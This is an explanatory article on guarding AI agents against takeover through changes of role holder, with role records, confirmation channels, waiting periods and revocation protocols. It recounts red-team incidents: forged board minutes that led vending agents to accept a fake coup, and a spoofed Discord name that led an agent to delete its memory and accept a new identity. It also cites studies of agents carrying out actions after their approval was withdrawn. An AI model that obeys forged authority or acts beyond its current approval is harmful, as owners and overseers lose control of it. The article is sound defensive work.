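# Controls on changes of role holder for AI agents: separate-channel confirmation, waiting periods, two-person approval and early-request checks

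## How a change of role holder can be used to take over an agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks through tools such as email, a payment system or a store of files. Many agents work from standing instructions, which they keep following for weeks or months. These instructions usually mention the people who must approve spending, receive reports or switch the agent off. Whoever writes the instructions can identify these people by name or by role, and the choice starts to matter when one of them leaves.

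The running example is an invented company that tells its purchasing agent to get the finance director's approval for every payment above $10,000. The finance director is currently Hale, so an instruction to "get Hale's approval" would have the same effect for now. The company names the role instead because it expects to keep using the agent after Hale leaves the post, and because it trusts the role more than the person, since any finance director knows the budget and answers to the board for it. Naming the role also saves the company from rewriting every agent's instructions each time somebody changes jobs.

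In March, Hale retires and Byrne succeeds her. A role-tracking agent takes "the finance director" to mean whoever holds the role when the agent acts, so it asks Byrne. An occupant-tracking agent takes it to mean the person who held the role when the author wrote the instruction, so it keeps asking Hale.

Where a British Act gives a power to the holder of an office, section 12 of the Interpretation Act 1978 presumes that "the holder for the time being" may exercise it, unless the Act shows a contrary intention. AI agents have no such settled rule for interpreting role words. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), which introduces a test of whether agents stay within the authority their users gave them, contrasts agents with traditional software, where role-based access control precisely limits what each role may do. A language-model agent instead receives its authority in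 ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context.

### What each kind of agent gets wrong

The occupant-tracking agent keeps following instructions from people who have left. If Hale left on good terms, the harm is mostly inconvenience, because approval requests go to a mailbox that nobody reads and payments stop. If the company dismissed her, she can still approve payments, and so can anyone who gets into her old account.

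The role-tracking agent has the opposite weakness: it obeys whoever appears to have taken over the role. It cannot observe an appointment directly, so it relies on a message, a document or a directory entry, and then takes orders from the person named there. Anyone who can plant false evidence of an appointment can therefore choose whom the agent obeys. They don't need to steal Hale's password or alter the instruction, so an auditor who later read the instruction would see no change.

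So the danger lies in the change of holder, meaning any event by which a role passes to someone else, falls vacant or is suspended. The holder is the person or other agent who fills the role at a given time. Every genuine change is backed by an appointing authority, the person or body entitled to decide who holds the role. For the finance director, that might be the chief executive or the board. A handover has several stages, and an attacker can intervene at more than one.

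The roles that the invented company's agents follow change holder 200 times a year in total. An assumed 1% of these changes are fraudulent, which makes two frauds and 198 genuine changes. A successful fraud costs $200,000, and each hour that a genuine new holder waits before the agents obey costs $50. With no controls, the company loses $400,000 a year if both frauds succeed. Making every genuine new holder wait one hour costs 198 × $50, or $9,900 a year. A control that stopped both frauds would therefore pay for itself if it delayed each genuine holder by less than about 40 hours, leaving aside the staff time it takes. This limit depends heavily on the assumed fraud rate, and at 0.1% it falls to about four hours.

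### Three routes of attack

An attacker can pose as the present holder. Hale is still finance director, and the attacker writes as Hale from a lookalike address or a chat account in her name. This works equally well against both kinds of agent, because nobody claims that the role has changed hands. In an obvious variant, the attacker writes as Hale to announce a new phone number or account. This isn't strictly a change of holder, but it warrants the same checks because it also gets the agent to obey a new source.

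An attacker who fakes an appointment admits to not being Hale, but claims that she has left and that the attacker or an accomplice has replaced her. The evidence might be a forwarded announcement, board minutes or an altered entry in the staff directory. If the role exists to restrain the agent, a false notice that the role is vacant or suspended may be enough, without naming a successor. An occupant-tracking agent is immune to these forgeries because it does not check who holds the role now.

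The attacker can also obtain a real appointment by manipulating the appointing authority. For example, the attacker deceives (perhaps with invented references), pressures or bribes the chief executive into naming an accomplice as interim finance director while Hale is on leave. The agent then correctly identifies the accomplice as the role holder. The register lists the accomplice, and the chief executive confirms the appointment if the agent asks.

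Five controls recur in what follows, and they cover these routes unevenly.

| Control | Posing as the present holder | Faked appointment | Real appointment obtained by manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role record: a protected register, outside the agent's conversation and memory, of who holds each role and since when | Helps if it also lists the account the holder writes from | Strong: an announcement alone changes nothing | None: the entry is accurate |
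| Separate-channel confirmation: checking a change through a contact route that was on file beforehand and that the announcement did not supply | Helps only if the agent checks requests this way too | Strong | Weak: the appointing authority confirms its own decision |
| Two-person approval: a change takes effect only when two entitled people have each approved it | None | The attacker must deceive or imitate two people | The attacker must manipulate two people |
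| Waiting period: a fixed time between the announcement and the agent's obedience | None | The real holder has time to object | Colleagues have time to notice and reverse it |
| Early-request check: extra scrutiny of what a new holder asks for soon after a change | None | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

The column for posing is nearly empty because these controls apply to changes of role holder, and someone who poses as Hale doesn't change who holds the role. The defence against posing is ordinary authentication, which verifies that a message comes from Hale's own account and that Hale is the one using it.

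### Why the agent's own judgement is a weak defence

Even a capable model that has been told to obey whoever holds a role can be taken over with a false report that the role has changed hands. In its published guidance for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic says it wants Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to treat instructions inside a document or an email as information, not as commands. The second rule is sensible, but it doesn't stop an attack that uses forged minutes containing no commands, only a report that Byrne is now finance director. The agent takes this as information, then obeys Byrne because its real instruction is to obey the finance director.

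*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study that supplies one of the incidents below, argues that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve and what they owe to each party. Apart from their set-up text and the conversation so far, the agents in the study had no reliable way to tell an owner from a stranger, and they tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively. The underlying problem is that a language model takes in its instructions and everything else it reads as one stream of text.

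An agent that doubts a user's claimed role at first can still be persuaded to accept it. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines what happens after a model correctly says that it cannot verify a user's claim to be its developer. The user invites the model to test the claim with its own questions, and the model can then declare the claim verified, even though the only new evidence is text from the same conversation.

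### A mistaken election

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that experiments with businesses run by AI, had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of the trial, for which they decided to put a second agent over Claudius as chief executive. There was a vote on the new agent's name.

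A staff member named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg" as a name for the chief executive. A colleague told Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people overseeing the trial had to take back control and give the role to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen for it.

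Nobody forged anything in this case. The claim about the vote was wrong, but the more interesting mistake was that Claudius took a show of support for a decision by someone entitled to decide. Even an honest and unanimous poll would have appointed nobody, because the appointment was up to the overseers and they had made their choice. If only the overseers had been able to edit the role record, the announcement would have been harmless, however confused the agent was. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation for this phase, and it suspects that many of the agents' troubles came from their training to be helpful.

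### The forged board minutes

In mid-November 2025 the same partners installed a vending operation in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let the journalists try to break it. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal columnist Joanna Stern, describes the test. Claudius bought stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, in a channel that nearly 70 journalists had joined. The first version soon gave away nearly all its stock. For the second, Anthropic switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a supervisor agent, Seymour Cash, which in Anthropic's own shop had granted far more of Claudius's requests for leniency than it refused.

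For a while the new arrangement held, and Claudius turned down price cuts and special orders. Then Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, produced a PDF that purported to show the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She added forged board meeting notes that named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending.

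Both agents responded correctly at first. Claudius told Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated and called them an attempt to usurp Seymour's authority. Seymour answered that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise. It told Claudius to accept no directive based on the notes and to demand that Long get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on record. Stern mentions no such confirmation, but she reports that Seymour discussed the matter with Claudius and then accepted the coup, after which everything was free again.

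The check that Seymour asked for was weaker than it looks because it relied on Long, who had made the claim, to get the confirmation. Seymour also wanted it to come from an "actual board member", but the only list of board members in Stern's account is in the forged notes. If the four names came from that list, the forged notes also determined who could confirm the claim. The rule that Seymour's authority stood until disproved was good, but it existed only as a line in a chat between two agents, and further chat was enough to displace it.

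The forgers also suspended Seymour's role without asking for anyone to fill it. Anthropic's guidance lets Claude be less wary of unverified messages that ask for more caution than of those that ask for less, which is reasonable in most settings. But suspending a supervisor removes a restraint on the agent, even though it can look like a precaution.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested, as a partial explanation, that Claudius may have lost track of its goals and limits because its context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) filled up. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use. Neither point would reassure the invented company much, since an agent with standing instructions is the kind that accumulates months of text.

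### The changed display name

The third incident took place in a laboratory, where the attacker posed as the current role holder. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break a handful of agents that ran continuously. Each agent had an email account, a memory kept in files, access to the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands on its own machine. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and held administrative control. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

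In case study 8, Shapira and colleagues describe an attack on an agent called Ash, whose owner was Chris. A researcher other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected the impersonation by comparing the display name with the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes.

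The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier exchange there, including the suspicions it had raised. It judged from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and made no further check. It accepted an order to shut down the system, then deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. The researcher then gave the agent a new name and reassigned administrative access by inserting new instructions. Bau Lab's *Memory Dashboard* (2026), a log of the agents' file edits, dates the attack to 11 February and shows two complete rewrites of the memory file ten minutes apart, with the agent now called "Amber". Ash got its old name back only in a separate recovery session.

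One successful impersonation was enough to change the role holder permanently, because Ash's record of who was in charge was kept in files that Ash could rewrite on request. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed user ID into the agent's instructions, alongside the name. They add that this fix is specific to Discord and gets harder when an agent works across several services that share no stable identifier. The ID would also need to be stored where the agent could not edit it.

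In the same study, a researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents refused to cooperate. To make sure, they messaged Andy's Discord account, received a reply saying it was still Andy, and took this as proof. They were right, but the check would have given the same result if the account had been stolen. In that case, the agents would have rejected the real owner, who would have had no way to regain access.

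### How much weight the incidents carry

These are single cases, so we can't estimate a rate from them. People in the newsroom and the laboratory had been invited to cause trouble, and their successes made better stories than their failures. Shapira and colleagues say that their case studies are not robust evidence, and that several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. The incidents do show that the attacks are possible against models that were recent at the time, using nothing more technical than a PDF or a changed display name. The 1% in the running example does not come from these incidents.

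At least one attempt to use forged authority failed. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a later trial in which about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially sanctioned. Vendo rejected it, which may reflect a better model or a better set-up. But the testers were also asking for firearms and marijuana, and the relief that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs expressed was about illegal goods. Vendo may have rejected the request because of the goods, without assessing the letter. A fairer test of the forged letter would have attached it to an order for something ordinary, such as printer paper.

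## Recording who holds a role and the stages of a handover

In the newsroom and the laboratory, the agents worked out who was in charge by reading messages, so one persuasive document or display name could change their conclusion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists fabricated answers and losing track of a task over long contexts among the known weaknesses of language models.

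A role record lets ordinary software, rather than the model, determine who holds a role. Suppose the invented company's purchasing agent requests a $14,000 payment. The software around the model looks up "finance director" in the record, finds a single account and sends the request there. Before releasing the money, the payment system does its own lookup and accepts an approval only from that account. The model can still draft the request and explain the purchase, but any conclusion it has drawn from its messages about who is finance director doesn't affect the payment.

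### What the record contains

A workable record needs only six fields for each holder.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Finance director | Matches the wording of the standing instructions |
| Permanent account identifier | Account 40718 | Stays the same when a name or email address changes |
| Appointing authority | The board | Shows whose confirmation counts |
| Start | 1 April, 09:00 | Separates orders given in office from earlier ones |
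| Status | Waiting | Tells the agent which stage the handover has reached |
| Evidence | Board minute, and a note of the call that confirmed it | Lets an auditor repeat the check |

The record identifies Byrne by account number because anyone can change a display name, as the attack on Ash showed. The finance director's approval powers belong in a separate table, attached to the role. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses how agent systems distribute authority, also distinguishes a concrete participant from the authority assigned to it. If one entry held both the person's details and the role's powers, the clerk who enters Byrne would probably copy Hale's entry, including any extra power Hale received for a project years ago.

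Each change should add an entry and leave the earlier ones intact. If Byrne's entry overwrote Hale's, nobody could later check whether an approval dated 30 March came from the person who was finance director that day. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a versioned record of this kind for payments, which also holds the purpose of each grant, its limits, and any requirement for approval by several people. Executives of the company that sells the system wrote the paper, so it is more useful as a checklist of fields than as evidence that such records prevent fraud.

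The identifier is harder to choose when the holder is itself an agent, as Seymour Cash was. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (with its own instructions and tools) and the running process. Many agents can run on the same model, and a process may last only minutes, so the record should name the configured agent, using an identifier that the company assigns. If someone swaps the agent's model or rewrites its instructions, the company should treat this as a change of holder, because the board did not choose the new configuration. Many organisations could not fill in this field at all. *AI Identity* cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys (passwords for software), and a payment system cannot tell two agents apart if they use the same key.

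### Who may write to the record

The agent must be able to read the record but not change it. The holder shouldn't have write access either, or Hale could extend her own term. In the invented company, the board decides who is finance director, and the company secretary, who has no power to appoint anyone, enters the decision with its evidence. Whoever administers the database can in practice appoint anyone, so the board should receive a log of all edits, which the administrator cannot alter. The appointing-authority field needs the most protection because an attacker who changed it from "the board" to an accomplice's name could obtain an appointment that passes every later check.

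A company's personnel system can supply evidence for an entry in the role record and trigger an alert when somebody leaves, but it shouldn't replace the record. It is the best of the lists most companies already have, because trained staff maintain it and employees usually can't edit their own job titles. However, it exists mainly to pay people. Staff may enter a change late or backdate it, interim cover may not appear, and three regional managers may have the title "finance director" without any authority over the company's payments. A chat profile is much weaker evidence, since users can often write their own titles. Its account number helps to recognise a sender but doesn't show that person's role.

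The agent's own notes are the worst source on who holds a role, and there is direct evidence of this. Agents with long-term memory periodically condense old conversations into short notes. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the notes preserve the standing of whoever supplied the information. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories from customer-service tasks. In one history of each pair, the user stated something directly, while in the other the same content came only from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third party's report.

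Of the 49 combinations of memory method and model tested, 48 sometimes turned the unauthorised version into a note that implied more authority than its source had. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average. The remaining combination saved none of these claims. When models worked from notes that omitted the source, they took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%, so they did not distinguish between the two. Mentioning the source in the note's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%, while a separate structured label stating the authority behind the note reduced them to 5.8%. In a run of the whole process, labels that a model assigned automatically cut forbidden actions from 16.9% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

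Those tasks came from airlines, shops and telecoms, but the same failure can occur with a line in a memory file such as "Byrne is now finance director". The company needs the record as well as a label, because a label could show that the line came from an unverified email but not whether Byrne is finance director.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants whose work affects several people, found systems that already tie a user's identity and authority to structured permission records. Its suggestions for future work include tracking who acts for whom as people and agents join a workflow.

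### The stages from announcement to full authority

The status field has values besides "in post" and "not in post". The table follows the handover from Hale to Byrne and adds two states that can interrupt any holder's term.

| Stage | Orders already given | New orders | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced: a message reports that Byrne will succeed Hale | Follow them | Obey Hale; treat Byrne like any other colleague | Continue |
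| Confirmed: the board has confirmed the change, and the record lists Byrne as successor | Follow them, and list those that will outlast Hale | Obey Hale until her last day | Continue |
| Waiting: the waiting period has time left to run | Follow them; once Hale has left, hold any with effects that the company could not undo | Obey Hale if she is still in post, otherwise nobody; queue Byrne's | Continue; once Hale has left, pause before irreversible steps |
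| Limited authority: Byrne is in post, with temporary limits | Follow them unless Byrne cancels them | Obey Byrne within the limits; refer the rest to the board | Continue; Byrne can stop any of it |
| Full authority: the limits have ended | Follow those that Byrne has renewed | Obey Byrne | Continue under Byrne |
| Suspended: the holder keeps the post but cannot use its powers | Hold them, except those that another authority also approved | Obey nobody in this role | Pause before the next irreversible step |
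| Vacant: nobody holds the post | Follow routine ones until a set date | Obey nobody in this role | Finish what the last holder approved; start nothing that needs the role |

The waiting period starts at the announcement, so if a company announces Byrne well before Hale retires, the period can end before Hale leaves. A sudden departure is harder to handle because the role has a named successor but nobody who can yet give orders. If a vacancy follows a dismissal for suspected misconduct, the agent should treat the former holder's orders as it would during a suspension.

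Limited authority and suspension both depend on a distinction in *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), which models agents that delegate tasks to one another. D is the most authority an agent has legitimately received, and E(t) is the part it can use at time t, which must always stay within D. Applied to roles, this means a suspended finance director keeps D while her E(t) is empty, and lifting the suspension restores her powers without a new appointment. A new holder's E(t) grows until it equals D. The model also limits restrictions to the branch of work that a problem affects, so suspending the finance director would not stop what the same agent does for the warehouse manager. The paper supports the model with worked examples, without experiments.

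A vacancy also causes a less visible problem. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents that outlive their owners, points out that monitoring and correction stop when the owner is gone. The invented company would survive Hale's departure, but if she was the only person who read the purchasing agent's weekly report, the agent's mistakes would go unnoticed. The record should therefore name someone to receive reports during a vacancy, without giving that person the power to approve payments. The agent must also keep applying the approval rule during the vacancy, so a payment that needs the finance director's approval has to wait. Otherwise, the vacancy would remove the limit on spending.

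### Withdrawing authority at once and granting it slowly

Under these rules a person can lose authority in seconds but gains it only in steps, a difference justified by the costs of a mistake. In the running example, one successful fraud costs as much as 4,000 hours without a finance director. Suppose a report arrives that the board has dismissed Hale, and checking it takes four hours. Suspending her during the check costs $200 if the report is false. The suspension is worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is true and that Hale would commit such a fraud within those four hours.

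An attacker can exploit this by sending a false report of removal, which freezes part of the agent's work. Sending one takes almost no effort, and the attacker can send another the next day. A freeze at the wrong moment can do damage, for example if a supplier will cancel a contract unless it is paid by Friday, or if the suspended person is the security officer who would have responded to a break-in.

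The most important safeguard is that removal stops the old holder's orders without passing control to anyone. If the deputy automatically took over, a dishonest deputy could fake Hale's removal to gain command of the agent, bypassing the slow steps for a new holder. Without an automatic successor, a faked removal would only cause a pause.

The company can also limit who can trigger the pause. The board, the personnel office, the security desk and Hale herself could each suspend the role alone, while a report from anyone else would only start a check. Removal would then be easier than appointment, but not open to anyone who can send an email. If the report turns out to be false, Hale should get her powers back, with no new waiting period, as soon as the board confirms that she is still in post. The agent can't take her own word for it, because a finance director who really had been dismissed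 would claim the same thing. The power to switch the agent off should never depend on one role alone, because suspending that role would then disable the switch.

An unavailable record causes a similar problem. Khan and Syed's model denies a request by default if the required status information is missing or out of date. This blocks an attacker who hides a suspension, but it also lets anyone who can take the record offline stop every agent that depends on it. Letting agents use a recent copy of the record for small payments would limit the damage.

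### Orders left by a former holder

When Hale retires, the agent still has her orders. The company can't cancel them all without stopping the rent payments, but keeping them all would let her go on running the department. Orders that serve the company, such as a monthly payment to the cleaners, should continue while Byrne reviews them. Any that Byrne hasn't renewed by a set date after she gains full authority should lapse. Orders that serve Hale personally, such as an instruction to copy the accounts to her private address, should end on her last day. If Hale's appointment turns out to have been forged, none of her orders was ever valid, and the company has to find and undo what it can.

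The same caution applies if the company replaces the purchasing agent itself. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that plans and pending actions inherited from another agent are not authorisation, and recommends that the successor check its authority again before resuming the work.

Dismissal is harder, because the right treatment of an order depends on what else supported it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that a list of current permissions is not enough to decide this. In their example, an agent has scheduled a data export, and the organisation then withdraws the permission it gave to the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may go ahead if the organisation had also given the agent permission directly. Before the withdrawal, the permissions look the same in both cases. In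 the invented company, the equivalent question is whether Hale alone approved a software contract or the board also approved it separately.

The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. With N people or agents below the organisation itself, N(N−1)/2 optional grants can be present or absent without changing who can pass permission to whom. Five people can have 10 such grants, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories that look the same today but may call for different decisions after later withdrawals. Software can tell these histories apart with ten bits of storage if someone recorded which grants were made at the time.

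Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of histories that have the same current permissions, the same later withdrawal and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A model scores only if it answers both correctly, so refusing everything scores zero. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each attempted 16 pairs. When they saw only an automatic extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long (under 200 words), three models got no pairs right and one got two. When they also received a trusted decision to allow or deny the action in question, three got all 16 right and one got 15. With a dummy lookup that contained no information about permissions, every model scored zero.

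The trusted decision was the answer, so the high scores show only that the models will use a correct decision when software supplies it. The low scores don't prove that models can't reason about authority. In a separate test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two extracts in every pair were identical, so the fact that decided the answer was missing. With the full history, the same model got 30 of 32 pairs right.

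This result supports recording the basis for each standing approval alongside the list of role holders. The experiment did not test role records directly. The permissions were synthetic, no role changed hands, and the decisions supplied to the model were always correct. A real record can contain a forged entry, and a model that follows correct decisions this reliably may also follow a wrong one.

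Two further results bear on where to keep the information. Two of the open models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right when they maintained their own compact memory of permissions as events arrived, against 94 and 88 when they received the exact ledger. The second result compares a gate that could block actions with a set-up that could not. The model's decisions were equally poor in both, and it attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 runs of each. The gate blocked all eight, whereas all eight took effect in the other set-up.

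### Stopping work that is already in motion

Updating the record stops new approvals, but it may not stop a payment that the agent prepared under Hale and queued an hour before her dismissal. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured what agents do when an approval becomes invalid during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on.

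Without any signal, every model completed the unauthorised action in most runs, from 25 of 36 for GPT to 34 of 36 for Google's Gemma. A plain notice that the approval had changed cut this to one run for GPT and none for Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet, though Gemma still did it in 10 runs and Qwen, from Alibaba, in 15. A tool for checking the current status helped only models that used it. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised actions fell to two, while Sonnet's fell only from 30 to 22. In these tests the owner changed the approval and no new owner took over, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a role record that the model can choose whether to consult. The company should notify every agent when a role changes hands, and the payment system should check the record as it pays. If the check comes just before payment, approval can be withdrawn between the two, and in Santos-Grueiro's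 tests the action still went through when this happened. The services closed the gap by making the check and the action a single operation.

Pressing "cancel" is not a reliable substitute. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several agent frameworks. In A2A, a protocol agents use to pass each other tasks, an agent tries to cancel the task, "but success is not guaranteed". CrewAI has no stop command, and in AutoGen some tools run to the end once started.

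*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for confirming that nothing can still happen under a withdrawn authority. Applied to Hale, it would work as follows.

1. A central ledger retires her authority. From then on, nobody can issue a new permission that depends on it. The same entry fixes the list of systems involved and of messages in transit between them.
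2. The software traces every task, queued message, scheduled job and delegated credential that relies on the retired authority.
3. Each system that can cause a real effect, such as the payment service, puts up a fence: it refuses anything that arrives afterwards under that authority.
4. Each system accounts for the work it holds, including whatever it accepted before its fence went up. It also matches messages in transit with their arrival or refusal, since two systems can both report an empty queue while a message travels between them.
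5. A checker combines the signed reports into one of three verdicts: nothing can still take effect, something can, or the evidence is incomplete. Running out of time never counts as success.

Work that has separate approval can continue. If the board had independently approved a payment, the software can explicitly switch that payment, but no others, to rely on the board's approval. If the company's rules required both approvals, losing Hale's stops the payment.

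An implementation was tested in 17 scenarios. The most informative ones followed an action that the agent had scheduled before anyone intervened. In two runs, the controller only sent a cancellation, and the action took effect even though the worker acknowledged the message. In another run, the controller retired the authority centrally but put up no fence, and the action still took effect. In two runs with both measures in place, the system refused the action. It also refused after a restart, and when a process tried to act on an outdated copy of the ledger. All 17 scenarios ended as specified in advance, and a separately written checker produced matching results and rejected 44 falsified logs.

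These are a few controlled runs of software written for the paper, on a local system with simulated effects and no outside payment provider. They show that a cancellation differs from a fence, but not how many banks or suppliers could put up such a fence. If a provider offers no way to put one up, or to find out what it is still processing, the protocol can only report incomplete evidence.

The invented company could adopt the central idea with little effort by numbering terms of office. If Hale's term is number 7, every approval she gives is marked 7, and after a dismissal the payment system can refuse them all with one setting. After an ordinary retirement, the company would leave term 7 open until Byrne had reissued the approvals she wanted under term 8. Neither method recalls money that the bank has already accepted for transfer.

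### Sorting roles and actions by risk

A company can sort changes of role holder by the worst order that the new holder could give. A change in who orders the office coffee doesn't need these controls. Blackburn and colleagues sort payments in a similar way, into three tiers based on factors such as the payee's history, the amount and whether the payment is reversible. The tier determines how rigorous the check must be. A recent copy of the authority status may be enough for a routine payment, but a risky one needs a live lookup.

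| Risk | What the holder can order | Controls on a change of holder |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stock reports, stationery | An entry in the role record |
| Medium | Refunds, ordinary payments to existing suppliers | The entry, separate-channel confirmation and a period of limited authority |
| High | Large transfers, new payees, release of personal data, switching off the agent or its monitoring | All five controls |

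An assessment of whether a role's actions can be reversed should include their consequences. Someone can restore a supplier's old bank details in a minute, but that doesn't bring back payments already sent to the false account. The power to appoint someone to a role belongs in the same class as the role itself, since an attacker who can't become finance director directly may try to become the person who appoints one. If a modest role has a single dangerous power, it is often easier to move that power to another role than to put every new holder through the full procedure.

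Sorting roles by risk greatly reduces the cost of delay. A one-day wait after each of the company's 200 annual changes would cost about $240,000, at $50 per hour of delay. If only 20 of those changes involve high-risk roles, limiting the wait to them reduces the cost to $24,000. The saving is real only if the roles in the other 180 changes can't cause a $200,000 loss, so the company has to review a role's class each time someone gives it a new power.

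## Confirming a new holder through a separate channel

Changes to medium- and high-risk roles need separate-channel confirmation, which means checking the change through contact details that did not come from the announcement. If an email announces that Byrne will succeed Hale, replying to that email doesn't confirm the change, because the reply goes to whoever sent the announcement. Calling a phone number in the signature or joining a video meeting through a link in the email has the same problem. It is safer to call Osei, who chairs the board, on the number the company has held for him since last year, because the sender did not choose who answers it.

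### Is this Byrne, and did the board appoint her?

Whether a message came from the person it names and whether that person holds the role are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as settling both. Suppose Byrne, a finance analyst, writes from her own account to say she has got the top job. Her message will pass every login check, but she may be lying about the job. Or suppose the board really did appoint her and announced it on the company's website. Anyone who reads the announcement can then write to the agent as Byrne from a new address and claim she hasn't had time to register it. If someone calls Osei to check the appointment, he will truthfully confirm it, and the impostor will get the role.

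The first mistake also happens without dishonesty. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a finance director can hold a delegation that the company has since amended, so her authentic credential no longer matches her current authority.

Only the appointing authority can confirm who has been appointed. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent's actual authority in law depends on what the principal, the person it acts for, indicates. The paper discusses shopping agents and their users, but the same reasoning applies by analogy to a company office. Byrne's authority comes from the board's decision, and her own statement about it is second-hand even when true.

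### The procedure in order

Ordinary software should run these steps, and people should answer the questions. If the language model chose whom to call, a persuasive message claiming that Osei's number had changed could lead it to call the wrong number.

1. **Hold the change.** The record shows Byrne as announced, and the agent keeps obeying Hale. A deadline in the announcement doesn't shorten the hold.
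2. **Look up a contact route.** The software takes the appointing authority from the role record and the phone number or device from a protected contact list. It ignores all contact details in the announcement.
3. **Ask the appointing authority.** On the phone, "Who will be finance director from 1 April?" is a better question than "Can you confirm Byrne?", because a busy person can say yes to the second without thinking.
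4. **Bind the newcomer to a permanent identifier.** Osei knows that the board chose Byrne, but he probably doesn't know that account 40718 is hers. A personnel officer makes that link after checking her identity, preferably in person. If she is joining from another company, there is no old contact route for her, so the people who recruited her should make the introduction.
5. **Tell the outgoing holder.** Hale receives a notice at every address on file, with instructions for objecting. She is likely to notice a false report of her own retirement. Her objection pauses the change until the board answers, but it isn't a veto.
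6. **Log the answer.** The entry gives the question, the route, how long that route had been on file, who answered and when. The log should include refusals and unanswered attempts, which may be the first sign that someone is testing the controls.

The software never treats a lack of reply as confirmation. If Osei doesn't answer, the software tries another board member whose details are on file, and Byrne stays at the announced stage until someone entitled to confirm the change does so.

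### A request on one device, an approval on another

A phone call can do all this, but the quality of its record depends on the caller's notes. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually known as CIBA, specifies a way to do it in software. One program makes a request, and a person approves it on a separate registered device. The specification's examples include a bank teller identifying a customer and a call-centre worker identifying a caller. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts the flow for financial services, for example when a customer authorises a payment at a fuel station.

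To confirm Byrne's appointment, the messages would run as follows.

1. The company's handover software sends a request to its login service, known in the specification as the OpenID provider, and proves its own identity. The request must contain exactly one hint about whom to ask, such as Osei's account number. It can also contain a short "binding message" and a requested expiry time.
2. The login service checks the software's identity and finds the user to whom the hint refers. It replies at once with a long random request number and a time limit, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
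3. The login service contacts Osei's registered phone. He proves his identity there and approves or refuses. His password never passes through the handover software.
4. The handover software keeps asking the login service for the result, by default waiting at least five seconds between attempts. Until Osei decides, it receives the reply "authorization_pending". In other versions of the flow, the login service sends a notice or the result itself to an address that the software registered earlier.
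5. If Osei approves, the software receives a signed ID token that identifies him, and the request number stops working. A refusal produces the error "access_denied", while a request that has run out of time produces "expired_token".
6. The software verifies the token, checks that the role record gives Osei authority to answer for the board, and marks Byrne as confirmed.

The company added the last check itself because CIBA can establish that Osei approved a request, but not that Osei was entitled to approve it. A refusal should go to the security desk, but an expired request may only mean that Osei was in a meeting.

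The hint in the first message must come from the company's own records, and this is the easiest part to get wrong. Fernandez and colleagues allow the program to collect the hint directly from the user, which is reasonable when a bank customer gives her own phone number. In a handover, it would let the fraudster who announces Byrne as the new holder also choose who confirms her. An accomplice could then tap "approve", and every later message could still be technically correct.

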